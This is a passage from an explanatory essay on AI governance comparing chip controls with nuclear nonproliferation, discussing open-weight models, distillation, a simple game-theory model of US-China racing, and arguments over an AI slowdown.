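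Uranium is easier to control than chips in other ways. It is radioactive, and enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab. A chip in a warehouse gives off no radiation, and many thousands of advanced chips are already in private hands. But chips become outdated within years, so control over new supplies would gradually matter more than the existing chips that governments failed to register.

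Altman and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Hatz finds that most studies of this idea stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than international institutions, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. An agency that kept accounts of chips and inspected large data centres seems more plausible than one that tried to track every model. It would still need a way to look for undeclared sites, something the IAEA lacked until after the Iraqi case.

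### Models that anyone can download

Such an agency could do little about models that are already public. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Some companies publish these. As with PGP, nobody can then recall the copies, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model, modify it and remove many of its safeguards.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law on publishing weights would not bind the companies that make them.

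For existing models, then, governments can only regulate use and control whatever else a criminal would need. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon still has to obtain germs or DNA, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order. Software makers can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. These measures can work without finding every copy of a model, but they are much less effective against harms that need only a computer, such as fraud.

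Future models are easier to control as long as training them takes scarce computing power. A government could require a company to test a model before publishing its weights, and a company that decided not to publish could keep control of the model unless someone stole the file. Even a thief would need many chips to run thousands of agents at once. But this control may not last long, because rivals can use one model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a method called distillation. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation. Without them, limits on the largest training runs might delay the spread of a dangerous ability only briefly.

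### Racing and restraint

Alex Capri, a trade expert quoted by CBS News, says the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if they held back, but each speeds up AI development for fear of the other. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous racing is to the country that does it.

Suppose a country that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage worth $a$, and the rival loses the same amount. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each country that races also adds a chance $r$ of a disaster that costs both countries $D$. Whatever the rival does, the decision to race changes a country's expected payoff by

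$$a - rD$$

The table uses invented values of $a = 10$ and $D = 500$.

| Added chance of disaster ($r$) | Change from deciding to race | Payoff to each if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +7.5 | −5 |
| 1% | +5 | −10 |
| 2% | 0 | −20 |
| 4% | −10 | −40 |

At 1 per cent, each country gains by racing though both end up worse off, which is Capri's dilemma. At 4 per cent, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races, so it would not need a treaty or inspectors to restrain it. The atomic bomb was different because Stalin did not expect his own bomb to endanger him. In this model, evidence about the danger could matter as much as verification, provided both governments trusted it. However, the model leaves out AI's benefits and deliberate misuse, and leaders who think the danger is a hoax will see no reason to hold back.

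Some analysts therefore recommend starting with safety research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, suggests sharing cybersecurity practices and working together against terrorist misuse. But one study in Hatz's review found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

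Opponents of a slowdown can make a strong case from the history of encryption and of British machinery, where restrictions delayed foreigners for a while but hurt domestic companies and encouraged competitors. China might take the lead if it stayed out of a slowdown, and a slowdown that included China would be hard to verify. A slowdown would also delay new medicines, and it might give governments or a few large companies too much power over a technology that everyone uses.

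Supporters of controls can answer that they are not asking anyone to abolish AI. A few companies do the most advanced work, they depend on even fewer chipmakers, and several of their leaders say they want common rules. The CFC ban and the boiler laws worked under somewhat similar conditions, since few companies produced CFCs and the boiler laws let owners keep their boats. National rules for these companies therefore seem feasible now, but a worldwide limit does not, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants one.

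Without a worldwide limit, American companies could slow down safely only by using up some of their lead over China. In September, Trump put that lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two. General Groves was similarly confident in 1945 about the American lead over the Soviet Union, and he was badly wrong.
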